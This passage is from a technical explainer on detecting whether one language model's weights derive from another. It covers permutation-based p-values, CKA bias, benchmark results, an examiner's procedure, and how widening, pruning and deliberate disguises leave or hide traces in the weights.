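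For a gated MLP, a similar reduction would delete neurons that contribute nothing. For each group of neurons with the same gate row, it would sum the products of each neuron's D column and up row, then use the singular value decomposition of that sum to rebuild it from as few neurons as possible. Trained neurons are more likely to be nearly identical than exactly identical, so merging them requires a threshold, and fine-tuning can move a pair from one side of the threshold to the other. A copyist can also add duplicates on purpose, which the section on enlarged models covers.

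### No continuous rule exists

A cleverer sorting rule can't remove these jumps. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, study lists of n vectors with d coordinates each. A canonicalization maps every list to one of its equivalent versions and gives the same answer for all of them. It is continuous if sufficiently small changes in the list cause only small changes in the answer. Dym and colleagues prove that no continuous canonicalization exists in these cases:

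- reordering the vectors, when n and d are both greater than 1
- rotating or reflecting them all together, when n is greater than d
- rotating them without reflections, when n is at least d and d is at least 2

No continuous rule can choose which of two distinct points in a plane is "first" from their positions alone. Suppose the points move around a circle, always opposite each other, until they have traded places. The two positions are the same as at the start, so the rule must call the same position "first". But a continuous rule would have kept the label on the same point throughout, and that point is now in the other position. On a line, the points couldn't trade places without meeting, which is why sorting plain numbers is continuous, while sorting neurons by a number and carrying their weights along isn't.

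With the residual coordinates fixed, each neuron of an MLP is a vector of its gate, up and down weights, so the first case applies. Excluding duplicate neurons doesn't help, because the two points in the example never coincide. The second case covers embeddings, since a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates. Dym and colleagues don't treat all the symmetries of a transformer together, but these two cases rule out a stable form for the parts most worth storing in a registry.

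One remedy is to compute a quantity from several standard forms and take a weighted average. For reordering, this method sorts the vectors along several directions and weights each ordering in proportion to the smallest gap between vectors in that direction. As two vectors approach a swap in one ordering, its weight falls to zero, so the average never jumps. If no two vectors are equal, n(d − 1) directions in general position are enough, and no smaller number works for every list. An unweighted average would have to include all n! orderings to avoid jumps.

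For the gate rows of one layer of Llama 3.1-8B, n(d − 1) is about 59 million orderings. For rotations and reflections of that model's embeddings, the corresponding construction would need up to a number of forms that is more than 20,000 digits long. A few forms can be drawn at random instead, as Dym and colleagues did in a test where a small network had to recognise handwritten digits from 100 points listed in random order. Sorting by horizontal position gave 85.6% accuracy. Averaging with one of their weighted methods gave 75.5% with one sample, 85.6% with five and 88.4% with 25. The average is a stable score rather than a stable set of weights, so it is in effect another invariant.

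### What a registry can store instead

The registry can use just the stable parts of a standard form, keeping only the neurons and axes whose statistics differ from one another by much more than fine-tuning is likely to change them. This takes little work, but it may leave only a few outliers in each layer, and the registry has to guess in advance how much a copyist will train the model.

Invariants are more practical than a standard form. The spectra that Wang and colleagues store for the query-key and value-output products don't require choosing an order or axes, and they don't jump when singular values are nearly equal. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run each model on fixed texts and record how strongly each layer changes the internal vectors, how these changes vary from layer to layer and how far the vectors have moved. The record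 doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates and takes less than 0.3 MiB, but producing it requires running every model.

Whether a stored statistic is invariant to reordering can depend on how it is computed. Bin Adil and Aamir rely on singular values to catch disguised copies, but in its fast mode their tool computes these from a band of 192 rows. Shuffling a matrix's rows puts different rows in the band, so the fast version isn't invariant. They also list the standard deviation of each matrix's entries among the signals that stop working after a shuffle, although reordering can't change it. Their benchmark of 15 public models includes no deliberately disguised copy, so it doesn't test either point.

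Pairwise alignment avoids this instability. The best pairing of neurons can still change suddenly when two pairings are nearly tied, but their total similarities are then almost equal, so the score hardly changes. However, the registry must keep the full weights and repeat the alignment for every candidate. A sensible approach is to use invariants to find the few registered models worth checking, then align the new model with those.

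Aligning every model with one fixed reference works for a family of related models, but it can be unstable for a model unrelated to the reference. Such a model has only weak matches to the reference, and fine-tuning can rearrange those as easily as it rearranges a sorted list. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes its treatment of vision transformers as canonicalizing, but the method matches heads between checkpoints, so the result depends on the checkpoint it matches to.

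To help match neurons later, a registry could also store the dot products of each neuron's folded gate row with the embeddings of 64 agreed tokens. It follows from the algebra that rotating the residual stream doesn't change these numbers, and reordering the neurons only reorders the list. For Llama-2-7B, they would take about 45 MB in 16-bit format. How well this matching would work after long training is an open question.

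### Exact hashes and approximate comparison

A hash of the standard form would detect some disguised copies that a hash of the original file misses. If the copyist only reordered the neurons, the registry could hash each neuron separately and compare the hashes as an unordered set.

Even a rotation changes the hash of the standard form, because it leaves rounding errors. Rounding more coarsely before hashing doesn't prevent this, since some numbers always lie next to a rounding boundary. If the errors were a millionth of the rounding step, about 8,000 of the 8 billion numbers in Llama 3.1-8B would still round differently, and one is enough to change the hash. Any fine-tuning changes the weights far more, so recognising a descendant requires a score that changes gradually with the weights.

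Such a score can't always show what happened to the model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found the right parent for Nous-Hermes but mislabelled the model as a quantized copy, because the similarity was 0.9998 and the tool treats anything above 0.999 as rounding alone. They report that compressing a model to 4 bits or fewer changes its weights about as much as light fine-tuning does.

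## Turning a similarity score into evidence of shared ancestry

How strongly a similarity score indicates shared ancestry depends on how unrelated models score on the same measure. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.505 between the raw weights of Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.907 between the internal vectors of ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B, which come from different developers. Only the lower score is evidence of shared ancestry, and it is very strong evidence, because unrelated models score much lower on raw weights than on internal vectors. Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.034 for raw weights across 588 unrelated pairs, and 0.728 for internal vectors across 672.

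To interpret a similarity score, an examiner needs to know its null distribution, which is the distribution of scores when the two models are independent. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier researchers dismissed the plain distance between two models' weights as a sign of ancestry because some related pairs are further apart than some independent ones. Zhu and colleagues separated every related pair from every independent one using the same distance, by comparing each value with its own null distribution.

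### Simulating independent models by shuffling

Training hundreds of independent models to get a null distribution would be far too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues shuffle the neurons of the reference model instead. Neuron order is an arbitrary result of the random initialization, so the same training could just as plausibly have produced a shuffled version. A model independent of the reference should therefore resemble the original order no more than a shuffled one, while a copy that kept the inherited order should resemble the original more.

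Their test has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between the reference model and the examined model.
2. Shuffle the reference model's neurons at random, moving all the parts of each neuron together, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this T times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled versions that score at least as high) / (T + 1).

With T = 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues' pseudocode would return 0 in this case, but their reported results correctly use 0.01.

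The p-value is exact, so if the models are independent, a value of 0.01 or less comes up once in a hundred times, regardless of the similarity measure or the training data. The proof requires that the initialization not favour any order of the neurons and that training treat all the neurons in a layer alike. Standard initializations meet the first condition, and SGD and Adam meet the second. A training program that gave neuron 1 a higher learning rate than neuron 2 would violate the second condition. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also violates it for any fixed choice of neurons, but Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover dropout as long as the choice is random.

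Only the reference model has to meet these conditions. A developer who knows how the reference model was trained can therefore trust a small p-value without relying on the other side's claims about the examined model. A large p-value doesn't show that the models are independent, because shuffling a copy's neurons makes it look independent.

### A p-value from matched neurons

Shuffling has a practical limit, since a p-value of one in a million takes a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a statistic whose null distribution is known in advance. They solve the assignment problem between the rows of U in the two models, then measure how closely the resulting pairing follows the original order. If neuron i's partner is sᵢ places away from position i, the Spearman rank correlation for m neurons is

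r = 1 − 6(s₁² + … + s_m²) / (m(m² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and neurons 1 to 5 of the reference model match neurons 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the examined model. Two neurons are one place off, so the rank correlation is r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only the original order and the four swaps of neighbours give r of 0.9 or more. If the models are independent, all 120 orders are equally likely, so p = 5/120, or about 0.042. A layer with thousands of neurons has too many orders to list, but for independent models r√((m − 2)/(1 − r²)), where m is the number of neurons, approximately follows a t-distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom.

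A second version of the test matches the neurons' responses to random tokens instead of their up rows.

Each layer gives its own p-value. Because an examiner can shuffle each layer separately, the p-values are independent, and Fisher's method can combine them. The method sums −2 ln p over all L layers and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Weak evidence accumulates quickly, so if each of 32 layers gives p = 0.2, the total is 103 and the combined p-value is about 0.0015.

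The exact result applies to units whose order is arbitrary, such as MLP neurons. It doesn't apply to the rows of E, because the tokenizer fixes their order and the rows of two independent models may well match token for token simply because the tokens have the same meaning. It also doesn't fully apply to attention matrices, because coordinates can't move from one head to another and RoPE fixes the order of the query and key pairs inside each head.

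### Results on 210 pairs

Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. According to the public record, 69 pairs are related and 141 are independent. The table shows p-values for some of the pairs that include Llama-2-7B. "Floor" means 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic handles at full precision.

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Relationship | Distance, 99 shuffles | Matched up rows | Matched responses |
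|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | related | 0.01 | floor | floor |
| CodeLlama | related | 0.01 | floor | floor |
| Llemma | related | 0.01 | floor | floor |
| Orca 2 | related | 0.01 | floor | floor |

All 69 related pairs gave the smallest value each test can return. Llemma is the hardest of these cases. Zhu and colleagues put its further training at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's training, while papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues give 700 billion. Among models with 70 billion parameters, the up-row test linked the leaked model Miqu to Llama 2. It gave 0.571 when comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, an independent model.

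These tests fail against a deliberate disguise, as the theory predicts. On the three disguised copies that defeated HuRef (Llama 2 and two of its fine-tuned versions), the up-row test gave values between 0.517 and 0.772 and the response test gave values between 0.240 and 0.857, all consistent with independence.

### Matching twice

To recognise disguised copies, Zhu and colleagues match a layer's neurons between two models twice, first by their gate responses and then by their up responses to the same text. They then compute the rank correlation between the two matchings, which does not depend on the neurons' original order. A neuron's gate row and up row have to move together, so both matchings should find the same partners in a copy, but there is no obvious reason for them to agree in independent models.

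In this example, a layer has three neurons and two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The copyist rotates the residual stream by 90 degrees, which turns the inputs into (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and then reorders the neurons.

| Neuron | Gate row | Gate responses | Up row | Up responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | (2, 1) | 2, 1 | (1, 3) | 1, 3 |
| Reference 2 | (−1, 2) | −1, 2 | (3, −1) | 3, −1 |
| Reference 3 | (1, −1) | 1, −1 | (−2, −1) | −2, −1 |
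| Copy 1 | (1, 1) | 1, −1 | (1, −2) | −2, −1 |
| Copy 2 | (−1, 2) | 2, 1 | (−3, 1) | 1, 3 |
| Copy 3 | (−2, −1) | −1, 2 | (1, 3) | 3, −1 |

Comparing the stored rows would give the wrong match here, because the gate row of copy 2 is identical to that of reference 2, although copy 2 corresponds to reference 1. The responses aren't affected, because the rotation of the rows cancels the rotation of the inputs. Matching by gate responses pairs reference neurons 1, 2 and 3 with copy neurons 2, 3 and 1, and matching by up responses gives the same pairs. The rank correlation between the two pairings is 1, while the correlation with the original order is −0.5. Two unrelated pairings of three neurons would be identical by chance one time in six, but two unrelated pairings of the 11,008 neurons in a layer of Llama-2-7B would agree on only about one neuron.

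This robust test gave the floor value for all 69 related pairs and for the three disguised copies. It also works on models without gated MLPs if the examiner first trains a gated MLP to imitate each model's original MLP. Zhu and colleagues got 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ from the first layer alone for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.359 for GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT, which are independent.

Zhu and colleagues say the test withstands scaling of the MLP by any nonzero constant, but this is true only for positive constants. If the copyist multiplies U and D by −1, the up responses change sign and the matching avoids the correct pairs. In the example, no neuron would be matched to its true counterpart. Comparing absolute values fixes this, as it does in ordinary activation matching.

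### No proven error rate

The robust test returns a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a p-value, but no theorem guarantees how often independent models get a low value. The exact tests work because shuffling the reference model scrambles the pairing. In the robust test, shuffling scrambles both pairings in the same way, so their agreement doesn't change. This keeps a disguise from defeating the test, but it also means shuffling can't produce a null distribution.

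False matches could arise if independent models learn some of the same neurons. Matching on gate responses and matching on up responses would both pair these neurons, whatever their positions. Because each layer has 11,008 neurons, a small share of them would be enough to produce a low p-value. If 3% of the neurons in a layer agreed for this reason and the rest were random, r would be about 0.03, which corresponds to p = 0.0008. Over 32 such layers, the combined p-value would typically be below 10⁻⁵⁰. The exact tests avoid this problem because neurons that two models learn independently end up in unrelated positions.

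The evidence that this rarely happens is empirical. Over the 141 independent pairs, the robust test's values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. But Zhu and colleagues count only six base models among the 21, which makes 15 distinct pairings of origins, so these aren't 141 separate trials. If we treat them as 15 trials without a false match, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. This estimate is pessimistic because an even spread of values is more informative than the absence of false matches alone.

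The two OLMo models described earlier are a more demanding control because they learned from the same data. The robust test gave 0.809 after 100 million tokens, then 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 after 18 billion. This decline may be chance, since four random numbers will be in decreasing order one time in 24. But 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training, so it would be worth repeating the control over a full-length run.

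### A benchmark comparison

LeaFBench is a collection of related and unrelated models for testing methods that detect shared ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein used it to compare their rotation-based method, MDIR, with four others: REEF, which measures the similarity of internal vectors; HuRef and PDF, which use weights; and Gradient, a gradient-based fingerprint.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false matches |
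|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.812 | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| REEF | 0.892 | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 0.992 | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| PDF | 0.996 | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The last column is the most useful for accusations, where a false match does the most harm.

MDIR's threshold follows from its p-value, whereas the other methods need pairs whose relationship is already known to set theirs. Any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given MDIR the same result. HuRef did better than MDIR on one measure, the gap between related and unrelated scores relative to their spread (3.154 against 2.834), but Zhang and Goldstein point out that this measure isn't very meaningful for p-values.

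The developers of one of the methods produced these figures, and they left out the tests by Zhu and colleagues. By their own account, LeaFBench lacks pruned and enlarged models, and none of its models has transformed attention heads. HuRef's accuracy of 99.2% also suggests that rotated copies with new normalization scales are rare or absent, since that disguise defeats HuRef. The benchmark therefore shows that weight-based methods recognise ordinary descendants almost perfectly, but it provides little evidence about how well any of the methods recognise disguised ones.

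### Why internal vectors look alike

REEF and several similar methods use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The examiner runs both models on n probe texts and records one vector per text from each model. After subtracting each model's average vector, the examiner computes the dot product of every pair of vectors within each model, which gives an n × n table per model. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. The models can have different widths, and reordering or rotating the residual stream doesn't change CKA because the dot products stay the same.

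With few probes and many dimensions, CKA is close to 1 even for pure noise. Suppose both models produce independent random vectors with d coordinates of variance 1. Each vector's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot products with other vectors are random numbers of typical size √d. The n diagonal entries of the two tables therefore agree almost perfectly and contribute nd² to the sum of products, and the other entries cancel out. The sum of squares of each table is about nd² + n²d, so

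CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

For 200 probes and 8,192 dimensions, this is 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues measured on random vectors. An examiner would need about 156,000 probes to get below 0.05 at this width.

Debiased CKA corrects the error by leaving out the diagonal. If K and L are the two tables before centring, with their diagonals set to zero, it replaces the sum of products with

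tr(KL) + S(K)S(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(KL) / (n − 2)

where S adds up all the entries of a matrix. The second and third terms do the work of subtracting the average vector. In the random test, this correction brought the score down from 0.976 to 0.001.

Trained models still score high after the correction because they represent text in similar ways. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, which they treat as unrelated. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across the pairs, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average was 0.46, so some similarity exists before training and training adds to it.

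REEF treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. When Tang and colleagues applied this threshold to 672 unrelated pairs, REEF classified all of them as related. The errors are partly due to the threshold, and calibrating it on known pairs would help, but the scores for related and unrelated pairs also overlap. Even after debiasing, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues found a CKA of 0.740 for a related pair, Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna, and 0.857 for an unrelated pair, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B.

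The same method can also give very different results in different studies. ATTNDIFF changes one word in a prompt, records how each attention head's pattern changes, and compares the changes in two models using CKA. Zhang and colleagues report scores below 0.22 for unrelated model families, but Tang and colleagues tried the method on other models and got an average of 0.751 for unrelated pairs. With three numbers per head, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 3,072 numbers for each prompt pair. Over 60 prompt pairs, independent noise with that many dimensions would score about 0.98, although real attention changes vary in far fewer directions. An examiner has to measure unrelated pairs similar to the models being examined, rather than choose whichever paper is more convenient.

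Whether a match is correct also depends on what "related" means. ATTNDIFF gives FuseLLM-7B a score of 0.785 with MPT-7B, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because FuseLLM learned from MPT's outputs. The match would be false if "related" meant sharing weights, because the cosine similarity between FuseLLM's weights and MPT's is 0.0000, compared with 0.9997 between FuseLLM's and Llama 2's.

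### A procedure for the examiner

1. Write down the two files' hashes, the statistics, the layers, the probe texts and the threshold before computing any score. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to pick whatever looks most incriminating.

2. Score pairs that are known to be independent. They should have the same architecture and width as the disputed pair and, if possible, similar training data. For models of Llama 2's shape, Amber and OpenLLaMA are suitable. The control pairs must go through the same alignment as the disputed pair. When Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a rotation by least squares, they found that it aligned independent models as well.

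3. Score pairs that are known to be related, with both light and heavy further training. Vicuna, CodeLlama and Llemma cover a wide range for Llama 2. The examiner should also disguise one of these models and test it again. If the method misses these relatives, a low score for the disputed pair is no evidence of independence.

4. Correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

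5. Use several statistics that fail for different reasons, such as folded spectra, matched neurons and the robust test, and report all of them, including any that disagree.

6. State in writing what the p-value refers to.

The number of independent control pairs limits how small the p-value can be. If the disputed pair scores higher than all n control pairs, the p-value from this ranking is 1/(n + 1), so the smallest p-value from 20 pairs is about 0.048. Claiming a p-value of one in a million from 20 pairs requires assuming a shape for the tail of the null distribution. Without that assumption, smaller p-values need a symmetry argument, as in the exact tests or in MDIR.

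Checking one model against 37 registered models with three statistics takes 111 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about five or six of them would look significant by chance even if none of the models were related. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a single p-value has to be below 0.00045. The robust test of Zhu and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.049 for LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, so an examiner who skipped the correction would have declared these independent models related. Zhu and colleagues also tested eight matrices of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which reuses parts of Mistral-7B. The value matrix gave 10⁻¹¹⁴, which remains significant after correction, but the output matrix gave 0.010, which becomes 0.08 when multiplied by eight and is no longer significant.

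Some methods report the largest of many comparisons, so their scores can be well above zero even for unrelated models. *FNF* divides each model's activity into 64 groups of neurons that respond together, correlates every group in one model with every group in the other, and reports the largest of the 4,096 correlations. The largest of that many random numbers is typically 3.6 standard deviations above their average. Liu and colleagues got scores between 0.17 and 0.38 for unrelated models, so a new score should be compared with that range, not with zero.

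Fisher's method requires independent p-values, so it isn't a safe way to combine different statistics. Two statistics computed from the same neurons largely repeat each other. In the earlier example with p = 0.2 in each of 32 layers, counting every layer twice would change the combined value from 0.0015 to 0.000015 without any new evidence. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of statistics is always valid, though conservative.

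For the exact tests, the statement could read: "If these models had started from separate random initializations, and training had treated all neurons in a layer alike, a match at least this close would occur with probability at most p, after correction for N comparisons." For the robust test, the statement has to give the control pairs instead and identify the error rate as an estimate.

A model with a low p-value can still be more likely to be independent of the reference model than descended from it, because the p-value isn't the probability that the models are independent. Suppose an auditor compares a reference model with 10,000 others, one of which is a descendant, and flags every p-value below 0.001. The auditor will flag about ten independent models along with the descendant, so a flagged model has about a one in eleven chance of being related.

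When the p-value is as small as the test can report, coincidence is no longer a serious explanation for the similarity. A mislabelled file, a software error or a shared random seed is far more likely than coincidence, and no p-value accounts for the first two. A second examiner should therefore download both models again and repeat the test with separately written code.

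## Recognising a model that was widened, deepened or pruned

The matching methods described so far assume that every neuron and layer in one model has exactly one counterpart in the other. Enlarging or pruning a copied model breaks this assumption. Developers have ordinary reasons to do both. Enlarging a finished model costs less than training a bigger one from scratch, and a pruned model runs faster. Liu and colleagues use the term "weight repackaging" for enlarging a copied model and training it further. Most of the original weights remain after either enlarging or pruning, and the examiner has to find them.

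### Splitting a neuron in two

The simplest way to widen an MLP without changing its output is to copy a neuron's gate and up rows and divide its column of D between the two copies. In the worked example from the first section, the input is (1, 1) and the output is (16, 22). Here neuron 1 becomes two neurons:

| | Gate row | Up row | Hidden value | Column of D | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
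| Neuron 1, first copy | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 12 | (0.25, 0.5) | (3, 6) |
| Neuron 1, second copy | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 12 | (0.75, 1.5) | (9, 18) |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 2) | (3, −1) | 2 | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |

The contributions still add up to (16, 22). The total is unchanged for any input because the two new columns add up to the old one.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced this technique for pre-transformer networks in *Net2Net* (2015). If the two copies get equal halves of the column, they also get equal gradients, so they stay identical throughout training and the extra neuron is useless. *Net2Net* adds a little noise to prevent this, while *LEMON* (2023) divides the column unevenly, as in the table. *bert2BERT* (2021) has a variant that takes some of the new neurons from the next layer, which makes the method inexact but speeds up training. An examiner may therefore find neurons from two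 source layers in one layer of the enlarged model.

### Padding with zeros

A developer can also add new neurons and set their columns of D to zero. The gate and up rows can then hold any numbers, but they shouldn't all be zero, because a neuron with only zeros gets no gradient and never learns. New attention heads work the same way if their part of W_O starts at zero.

Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, give rules for enlarging six dimensions of a transformer, including the number of heads and the number of layers, without changing its output. Some rules need a correction factor. For example, attention scores are normally divided by √k, where k is the head size, so a developer who increases k has to scale up the queries or keys to compensate.

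RoPE adds another restriction, because its rotation speeds usually depend on the head size. Doubling the head size keeps every old speed, at every second position in the new set, so an exact expansion can put the old coordinate pairs at those positions and fill the others with zeros. For most other sizes the old speeds are missing, and the developer has to change the RoPE settings as well.

### Why normalization complicates widening

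Widening the residual stream is harder because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square (rms) of all the coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has an rms of 3.54. Padding it to (3, 4, 0, 0) lowers the rms to 2.5, so the normalized values become √2 times too large. This factor depends only on the two widths, so multiplying γ by 1/√2 corrects it for every input.

Repeating the whole vector, as in (3, 4, 3, 4), leaves the rms at 3.54. The matrices that read from the residual stream then only need their old columns halved and repeated in the same way. But repeating just some of the coordinates doesn't work, because the error in the rms varies with the input and no fixed γ can correct it. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have an rms of 3.54, but (3, 4, 3) has an rms of 3.37 and (4, 3, 4) has an rms of 3.70.

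LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and padding a vector with zeros changes its mean. *LEMON* instead repeats the vector as many times as it fits and fills the remaining coordinates with the vector's mean. This keeps the mean the same and changes the standard deviation by a fixed factor. For RMSNorm, it fills the remaining coordinates with zeros.

### Adding layers

Each block of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a block that outputs zero has no effect. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) uses this to extend Llama-2-7B from 32 blocks to 40. It inserts a copy of an existing block after every fourth block and sets W_O and D in the copy to zero. It then trains only the eight new blocks, so the original 32 keep their weights. An examiner who compares every block of one model with every block of the other will find those 32, whatever the new ones have learned.

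*Net2Net* had to insert an identity matrix instead, because its networks had no residual stream. This works with ReLU, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, but not with SiLU.

Depth up-scaling repeats layers without setting any weights to zero. Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B this way from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, by joining the first 24 layers to the last 24. The result has 48 layers, with layers 9 to 24 of the original appearing twice. Repeating layers changes the model's output. For example, a layer that adds half of its input turns 1 into 1.5, and a second pass turns 1.5 into 2.25. The enlarged model therefore needs further training before it works well again.

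### The marks each operation leaves

The table describes the weights right after each operation and before any further training, with γ folded. The entries follow from the algebra.

| Operation | Preserves the function | Visible mark | Effect on spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting neurons | yes | repeated rows of G | changes G, not DU |
| Adding neurons with zero output | yes | zero columns in D | changes G, not DU |
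| Adding heads with zero output | yes | zero columns in W_O | can change W_QᵀW_K summed over heads, not W_O W_V |
| Padding or repeating all residual coordinates | yes, for RMSNorm | E has a lower rank than its width | multiplies spectra by a constant and adds zeros, if any new columns in the reading matrices are zero |
| Inserting layers with zero output | yes | W_O and D are zero | none in the original layers |
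| Repeating layers | no | pairs of identical layers | none within a layer |
| Pruning neurons or coordinates | no | no internal mark | lowers singular values or leaves them equal |

The product DU is useful here because splitting a neuron only divides one term of the product into two, which leaves DU unchanged. A neuron with a zero gate row does change DU, because its up row and its column of D are arbitrary, so the examiner should remove such neurons before comparing DU.

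Rotation doesn't change the low rank of padded embeddings. If someone pads a model of width 4096 to 5120 and then rotates it, no coordinate is zero any more, but its embedding matrix still has 1,024 singular values of zero. The Procrustes calculation also works between unequal widths. Here M = E′ᵀE is a 5120 × 4096 matrix, and the same decomposition gives the best map from the smaller space into the larger one.

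A match alone doesn't show which model was derived from the other, but these marks may also help with that. If the larger model was grown from the smaller one, its extra neurons may be near-copies of others or have weak outputs. If the smaller model was pruned from the larger one, the extra neurons should look like the rest. After long training, these signs are only a hint about which model came first.

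### How training and noise blur the marks

Suppose training changes the two copies of a gate row independently, and each change is δ times as long as the row. Their cosine similarity then falls from 1 to about 1/(1 + δ²). A change of 2%, typical of a light fine-tune, leaves it at 0.9996, and a change as long as the row leaves it at 0.5. It falls to 0.1, roughly the highest value expected by chance among 14,336 random rows of width 4096, only when the change is about three times as long as the row. In practice the copies probably drift apart more slowly. After an uneven split, their gradients at first differ only in scale, and Adam largely removes that difference, so their gate rows take almost the same steps.

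Blocks of zeros disappear much faster. Adam can move a weight by about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way can go from zero to 0.02, an ordinary size for a weight in a large model, in 200 steps. The absence of a near-zero block is therefore not evidence against an inserted layer.

### A split that defeats the robust test

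Someone who wants to hide that a model was copied can split a neuron into two copies with different up rows, as long as both keep the same gate row. In the example, neuron 1 has up row (1, 3) and neuron 2 has (3, −1). Adding twice neuron 2's row to one copy of neuron 1 and subtracting it from the other gives (7, 1) and (−5, 5). Each copy gets half of neuron 1's column of D, which is (0.5, 1). For the input (1, 1), the copies' hidden values are 24 and 0, and their combined contribution is still (12, 24), because the added and subtracted parts cancel for every input.

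The up row (7, 1) now resembles neuron 2's row more than neuron 1's. If the copyist does this throughout a layer, with a larger multiple and a randomly chosen decoy for each neuron, matching by up responses finds the decoys, while matching by gate responses finds the true counterparts. The robust test of Zhu and colleagues checks whether these two matchings agree, so it should report that the copy is independent of the original, even though both compute exactly the same function. This follows from the algebra, but no published experiment has tested it.

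The disguise doubles the width of the MLP and leaves pairs of identical rows in the folded G, so it's easy to find for anyone who looks. The examiner can also reverse it with the earlier reduction for neurons that share a gate row, which adds up the products of their D columns and up rows. Here the sum is

(0.5, 1)ᵀ(7, 1) + (0.5, 1)ᵀ(−5, 5) = (1, 2)ᵀ(1, 3)

which is the original neuron. After further training the sum is only approximately a product of one column and one row, and its largest singular component gives an estimate. Searching for repeated gate rows should therefore come before any matching.

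### Matching unequal numbers of neurons

The assignment problem also has a rectangular version, in which some items stay unpaired. In the earlier three-neuron example, suppose the examined model lacks its second neuron:

| Dot products | Examined 1: (3, 3) | Examined 3: (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1: (4, 2) | 18 | 16 |
| Reference 2: (2, 3) | 15 | 8 |
| Reference 3: (−1, 3) | 6 | −4 |

The best choice is 16 and 15, which total 31. This leaves reference neuron 3, the one that pruning removed, without a partner. In real layers the examiner should use cosine similarity, because dot products favour rows with large norms when there are more rows than partners.

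Zhu and colleagues handle unequal widths by adding rows of zeros to the smaller model until both have the same number. These padding rows have no true partners, so including them can create false agreement between the matchings. Suppose a layer with 14,336 neurons is compared with one with 8,192, and the software assigns the 6,144 padding rows in order of position in both matchings. Even if the layers were unrelated, the two matchings would agree slightly, with a rank correlation of about 0.034, and the test would return a p-value of about 0.00003. Computing the correlation over only the smaller model's real neurons is safer.

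Duplicated neurons weaken the test, but it still works. If every neuron in a layer has two exact copies in shuffled positions, and each matching picks one of them at random, the two matchings agree half the time. The rank correlation is then about 0.5, which is still far too high to be chance with 11,008 neurons.

### Testing every layer against every layer

When the number of layers differs, the examiner can compare each layer of one model with each layer of the other and look for a pattern in the resulting table. Zhu and colleagues did this with the robust test for five pruned models:

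| Pruned model | Source | Layers matched | Matching source layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | 28 of 28 | all except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | 13 of 16 | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31, 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | 32 of 32 | 1–32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama-2-7B | 23 of 24 | 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1-8B | 16 of 16 | 1–15, 32 |

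All these maps keep the order of the layers, and some are very regular. The 3B model lacks every sixth layer from the 11th on, and Minitron lacks layers 16 to 31. This regularity is useful evidence because the test has no proven error rate, and accidental matches would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

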